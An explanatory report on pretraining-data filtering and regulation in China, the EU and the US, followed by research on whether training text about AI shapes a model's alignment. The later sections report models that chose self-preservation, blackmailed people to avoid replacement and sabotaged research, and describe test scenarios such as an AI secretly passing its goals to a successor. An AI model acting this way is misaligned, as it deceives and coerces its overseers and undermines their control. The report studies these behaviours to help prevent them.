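A neutral filter can produce an unbalanced corpus. If most people who overestimate the aid budget want to cut it, an accuracy filter will remove more posts by opponents of aid than by supporters, and the opponents may reasonably ask whether the filter is biased. The developer could answer by running it on matched pairs of documents with opposing views. If it keeps documents from both sides at the same rate, the difference in the full corpus comes from the documents' accuracy.

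A neutral rule is therefore the most practical of the three for pretraining, since a developer can check whether a corpus follows it without deciding how much of each opinion the corpus should contain. But someone still has to decide which claims are false, which is easy for claims about a budget but much harder for claims about the causes of a war.

### China's four requirements

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are China's main rules on generative AI. Article 7 requires companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to take effective measures to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. It doesn't mention representativeness. The rules don't define or rank these four qualities, so they don't settle whether a company should keep the forum post.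 Accuracy would be a reason to remove it, but diversity would be a reason to keep it if that includes diversity of beliefs.

Article 4 also requires services to uphold "socialist core values" and forbids them to generate content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the national image or spreads false and harmful information. These rules apply to what a model writes, but national standards extend many of them to the training data.

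The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, requires developers to check a random sample from each data source, such as a website. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", they may not train on anything from that source. The standard lists 29 types of such content, including pornography, gender discrimination, breaches of privacy and harm to the national image. Developers must then filter the remaining data. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must pass. An appendix describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each type of content that violates core values.

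The rule about sources can remove a lot of acceptable text. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 posts from a forum about local government and finds that 60 contain listed content. That is 6%, above the 5% limit, so the developer has to exclude the whole forum, including the other 940 posts. The list makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of an official scandal could count towards the 5% if a reviewer thought it harmed the national image. The filter would then make the corpus less accurate as well as less diverse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of a companion standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. In a note on the translation, CSET points out that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

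The final version of that companion standard, *Security Specification for Generative AI Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025), measures diversity by counting sources, which does not show how many points of view a corpus contains. Each type of data, such as text in one language, must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of it. A corpus could pass with 99% of its Chinese text from one company and 1% from another, although the effective number of sources would be only 1.02. A corpus drawn equally from 200 websites would fail if each website counted as a source, because each would supply only 0.5%.

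Developers who use foreign data must also combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, which the standard doesn't specify. They have to assess whether their data is authentic, but the standard includes no method for doing so and no test for objectivity.

The *Basic Safety Requirements* come closest to defining accuracy in a rule that the model's output should agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". These can contradict each other, as in the example, where the mainstream perception is that aid takes up a quarter of the budget. A model also can't avoid difficult subjects, because the standard requires it to answer all questions except obviously extreme ones and those that clearly try to elicit prohibited content. The test questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history.

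According to the introduction to the English translation of the *Basic Safety Requirements*, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the intense competition between Chinese developers.

Official bodies also supply data. In September 2026, the Cyber Security Association of China, the national internet emergency centre and other organisations released the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, under the guidance of the national internet regulator. Sina Tech's *Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 and Other High-Quality Datasets Officially Released* (2026) describes the 120-gigabyte corpus as high-quality, trustworthy and strictly processed, but does not describe the filters. The corpus gives developers a domestic source with official backing, but it is about 3% of the size of Dolma 3, so it can't determine the balance of a large training set by itself.

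People's Daily Online's *Mainstream Values Corpus Alliance Holds Working Meeting* (2026) describes high-quality, compliant and diverse corpora as a foundation for AI development. An alliance for mainstream values can more easily promote diversity of subjects, industries and media than diversity that includes political views outside the mainstream.

### Representative data in the EU and neutral answers in the US

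Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers have to judge this against the system's intended purpose. The article covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark students' work, but not general-purpose language models as such. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest.

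Knowing the intended purpose can resolve the conflict between representativeness and accuracy. Suppose a company is building a system to mark school essays. Some students will believe the false figure for foreign aid, so representative training data should include essays that repeat it. Each essay comes with a teacher's mark, and if the teacher correctly deducted points for the mistake, including the essay doesn't make the dataset inaccurate.

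Pretraining data has no such marks. A language model learns to predict the essay itself, including the false figure. A general-purpose model also has no single intended purpose or user population against which to judge representativeness. Developers who applied Article 10's wording to pretraining would therefore have to make choices that, under the article, depend on the system's purpose.

The US government instead regulates the answers of the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be nonpartisan, and that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks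 for them or can easily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model or its data.

For the aid budget, truth-seeking clearly favours the answer 1%. That answer is also neutral if neutrality means holding both sides' claims to the same factual standard, but not if it means giving both sides' figures equal weight. The order doesn't explain how to measure neutrality, and it is hard to describe as even-handed because the only ideology it names as one to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion.

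The order concerns a model's answers, so a developer could try to comply without changing its pretraining data. Post-training may be the easier place to start. Olmo 3's post-training datasets are far smaller than its pretraining corpus and much more lopsided, so a developer could check and rebalance them at lower cost.

### What disclosure laws reveal about filtering

Other laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires a high-level summary covering twelve categories. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" from providers of general-purpose models, so this part of the Act applies to pretraining data.

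In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that more detailed summaries still wouldn't make developers accountable, because they would show what is in a dataset but not why it is there. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect web pages, but outsiders don't know how these programs choose which pages to collect first. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards turns a series of improvised decisions into a tidy account, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

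Orr says California's law does cover cleaning and filtering, but part of the problem is that developers disclose so little. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similarly general descriptions by Google and Mistral. Readers can't tell from descriptions this general whether a developer removed every page containing a word on Shutterstock's list or kept only pages that resemble a textbook.

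Compliance with the EU requirement was poor at first. In March 2026, before enforcement began that August, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the official template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact quantities and requiring very little information about licensed data.

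Before Orr's article, Hugging Face's *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* accepted that listing the sources in each dataset would not be enough for full accountability, but argued that other forms of regulation would need this information. The two arguments are compatible, because someone who wants to challenge the exclusion of a forum has to know which sources the developer started with and which rule removed the forum. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes more broadly between problems in what disclosure rules specify, how authorities enforce them and what the disclosures achieve. Requiring developers to describe their filters would address only the first kind of problem.

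A disclosure law could also run into legal trouble in the United States. The AI company xAI argues that California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, exposes trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court on November 18, 2026 to reverse a judge's refusal to block the law temporarily, and that the court had not published a decision by November 28. LawAI explains that requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates its speech, so the ruling could affect other AI transparency laws. American courts are usually more willing to let a law require companies to state facts than to express opinions. A law that made developers justify their filters, as Orr's argument seems to call for, might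 therefore be harder to defend than one that made them publish the share of documents each filter removed.

China's companion standard on training data requires more detail than the California summaries contain. For each type of data, developers have to record how they filtered it, what the filter found and what they did with the results. But these records are for assessors, so the public still can't see which political views the filters removed. Article 19 of the *Interim Measures* also lets the authorities make a company explain its training data, but the officials and assessors involved must keep trade secrets confidential.

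Developers could disclose a filter's political effects without publishing their training data or the filter's code. An outside body could assemble matched pairs of documents with opposing views, and each developer could report the share of each side's documents that its filters kept. If all the pairs were public, though, a developer could adjust its filter to treat those documents evenly while still treating the rest of the web unevenly. The outside body would therefore have to keep some pairs secret and run the filters on them itself.

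## Filtering text about AI to shape a model's values

Models' political positions tend to match those in their pretraining data, and that data may similarly affect how they behave as AI systems. The web contains many accounts of AI deceiving or harming people, in science fiction, news and research on what could go wrong. Developers tell a chatbot that it is an AI, so it may behave as the AI systems in its training data do. If so, a developer could improve a model's conduct by removing these accounts or adding ones in which AI behaves well. Either change would make the corpus less representative of what people think about AI.

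### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that predictions of misaligned AI could help bring it about, because a model trained on blog posts about powerful AI with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the safety researcher Alex Turner.)

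Some of the early evidence came from a method that estimates which training documents most influenced a given output. For an output in which a model preferred to stay switched on, the method ranked a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, highest. In a reply to TurnTrout, Bronson Schoen noted that the next most influential passage was about a man too weak to crawl away from a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing the HAL script might have little effect.

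Other replies concerned what might be lost by removing such text. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wanted it made clear that developers should change how they train AI and that people should keep discussing how it might fail. TurnTrout added a notice agreeing with this. The commenter Raemon wanted future models to help align even stronger ones, and didn't see how they could do so without knowing how alignment fails. TurnTrout answered that the aim was never to keep a model ignorant of deception, since a model can know that deception exists without having repeatedly practised predicting that an AI will deceive.

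### Removing text about AI and adding more

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus, then continued with a midtraining stage on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents.

For the filtered models, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI. Some terms excluded a document on their own, including "HAL 9000", "large language models" and the names of AI companies. The list also excluded documents that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills". The researchers designed it to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled as showing AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus.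 It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure misalignment, basing them on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but would help an AI achieve many possible goals, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own.

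The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts and the other 1,503 on a textbook. For each question based on an article or podcast, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents took forms such as research papers, news articles and film plots. One model trained on the first set and another on the second, which made up about 1% of each model's training data. No documents were based on the textbook questions, so those questions tested whether the effect would spread to new situations.

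The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Training data | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
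| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Unfiltered, with badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Filtered, with well-behaved AI added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

Before post-training, adding accounts of well-behaved AI lowered the misaligned share on the article questions by about 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for filtering. Filtering on top of the added documents lowered the share by another 5 points, but after post-training the filtered version did slightly worse. It did slightly better (7.3% against 9.3%) when the prompt called the model a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". Tice and colleagues conclude that such small gains don't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

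Spreading the accounts of badly behaved AI throughout training left the model less misaligned after post-training than the model trained on unfiltered data, much as 4chan posts had made a model easier to detoxify. When the researchers added the accounts only during midtraining, the share of misaligned answers to the article questions rose to 67.2%, and it was still 44.6% after post-training.

The 67.2% result is better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models. The unfiltered model scored 44.7%, which is close to guessing. It was also the model most inclined to pick an option because of its position, which pulls a score towards 50% when the researchers average over both orders. Filtering also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the comparison can't show that the unfavourable portrayals caused the difference. The researchers also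 trained only one model on each version of the data.

The added documents modestly lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks, from 49% to 45% when they were used throughout training and to 47% when they were used only near the end. The filtered model scored 48%.

The protection also has limits. The researchers fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Such training is known to make models misaligned in unrelated conversations, and it did so in all four, including the one trained on accounts of well-behaved AI. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that the unfiltered model reverted to its old behaviour after harmless further training, but the better-trained models did not. After a larger test, the team said they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the claim.

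### How each method distorts the corpus

The blocklist removed a lot of text that a well-informed model would need. One flagged document was a news report on a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, where people discussed military uses of AI and some argued that it could reduce civilian casualties. Because company names trigger the filter, it would also remove any report that names the company responsible for a real failure. The filtered corpus is less representative of what people think about AI and is missing accurate information about what AI has done.

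The rule is also slanted, because it could keep a review that praised a robot lawnmower but would remove one that called it dangerous, no matter how accurate. The filter would therefore fail a test on matched pairs of documents with opposing views.

Adding text leaves all the warnings in place, but it slants the corpus in another way, because the AI does the right thing in every added document. These documents came to about 5 billion tokens in the main pretraining stage, roughly a ninth of the volume of text the blocklist flagged. Many look like news articles or research papers but describe events that never happened. A model could learn from them that AI systems have a much better record than they do. Labelling the documents as fiction would reduce this problem, but two collections of stories about virtuous AI worked much less well in the same experiment. Tice and colleagues suggest that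 stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that the main documents worked better because they resembled the test questions.

The researchers think some filtering could be useful. A model that never saw detailed descriptions of how developers monitor its reasoning might find it harder to work out when someone is watching. For most other text, they think a model benefits from seeing an AI consider a harmful action and reject it, whereas a filtered model probably knows little about such situations. They suggest that developers could add documents, attach commentary to existing accounts of misalignment, and remove a few especially harmful texts.

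Commentary has the advantage of leaving the original text intact. In a 2025 reply to TurnTrout, a commenter called Knight Lee suggested inserting remarks by a "good AI" into worrying documents, but admitted that this sounded far-fetched. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried something similar with harmful text in general. They had a language model write short first-person reflections based on a written set of values, then inserted these into about 10% of pretraining documents. A special marker before each reflection separated the assistant's opinion from the original text.

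The models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. All the versions trained with reflections resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than a model that learned nothing from the harmful documents. The versions that had reflections from the start also followed the written values more closely and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character in the reflections.

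Minder and colleagues found that adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining didn't improve choices in those dilemmas. This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late additions gave most of the benefit, but the two teams used different text and tests, so both could be right. Whether late additions work matters to developers because they can test one on an existing model, whereas testing an early addition requires pretraining again.

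None of these methods determines which values a developer should promote. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the approach to compassion for animals. Few people want an AI that deceives its developers, but people disagree widely about how much animals matter, and a developer could use the same approach to slant a corpus towards either side.

### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test on a larger and more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

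On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as the hypothesis predicts, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third, and neither was consistently better than the other. In tests where the copies acted as agents, such as attempting impossible coding tasks without cheating, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

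OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment more prominent in the model's training, whichever choice the AI in them makes. This would also explain why accounts of bad behaviour sometimes improved Tice and colleagues' models. If OpenAI is right, developers don't need to remove the bad examples or write only good ones. But OpenAI calls its results preliminary, and it tested only one kind of document.

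The good examples did help in one test, a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone. Anthropic had found in 2025 that its own and other companies' models would sometimes do this to avoid being replaced. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The research behind that statement is more tentative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when a model had to act as an agent with tools, it relied on expectations from pretraining. They say these most likely came from science fiction. In support, they found that Claude was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

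Anthropic left the science fiction in the corpus and trained models on additional text: documents about its constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, and openly fictional stories about AI that behaves well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results show that adding text can change the behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. Testing that would require pretraining a model without the science fiction.

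Kutasov and colleagues also fine-tuned a model without pretraining-style text, using 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced misalignment in their tests just as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples written to resemble the tests. A developer who can get such results in post-training has less reason to alter what the corpus contains about AI.

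### What answers to described situations can show

The main results in *Alignment Pretraining* come from questions with two fixed answers. A low score shows that a model gives the aligned option a higher probability when the question describes the situation and both choices. It doesn't show what the model would do if it came across the same opportunity during a long task, and Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for such a test.

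The questions measure something relevant, since models fine-tuned on bad advice scored much worse on them. The textbook questions also make it unlikely that the models had only memorised answers. But both sets cover similar risks in the same format, so the textbook questions are a fairly easy test of whether good conduct carries over to new situations. The effect mostly disappeared in OpenAI's tests, which were much less similar to the training documents.

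Ordinary post-training can also produce low scores. Olmo 3, which is about the same size and had none of the added documents, chose the misaligned action on 15.2% of the article questions. The model pretrained on accounts of well-behaved AI scored 13.2% after a shorter version of the same post-training. The added documents may therefore help a developer with thorough post-training less than the fall from 44.7% to 9.2% suggests.

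Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show the difference between describing a value and acting on it most clearly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an imaginary charter for assigning crews to trading ships. The charter gives work to qualified crews who have had less of it, regardless of price. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter's choice later differed from the cheapest crew, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

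Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice reduced this to 13%. In conversation, however, the two versions of the model gave similarly accurate answers about the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a test made up only of questions about their values would have missed nearly all of the change.

Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. The first version kept choosing it as the price rose, while the second chose it less and less often. Varying the price measures how much a model will sacrifice for a value, which a question can't measure if neither answer requires a sacrifice.
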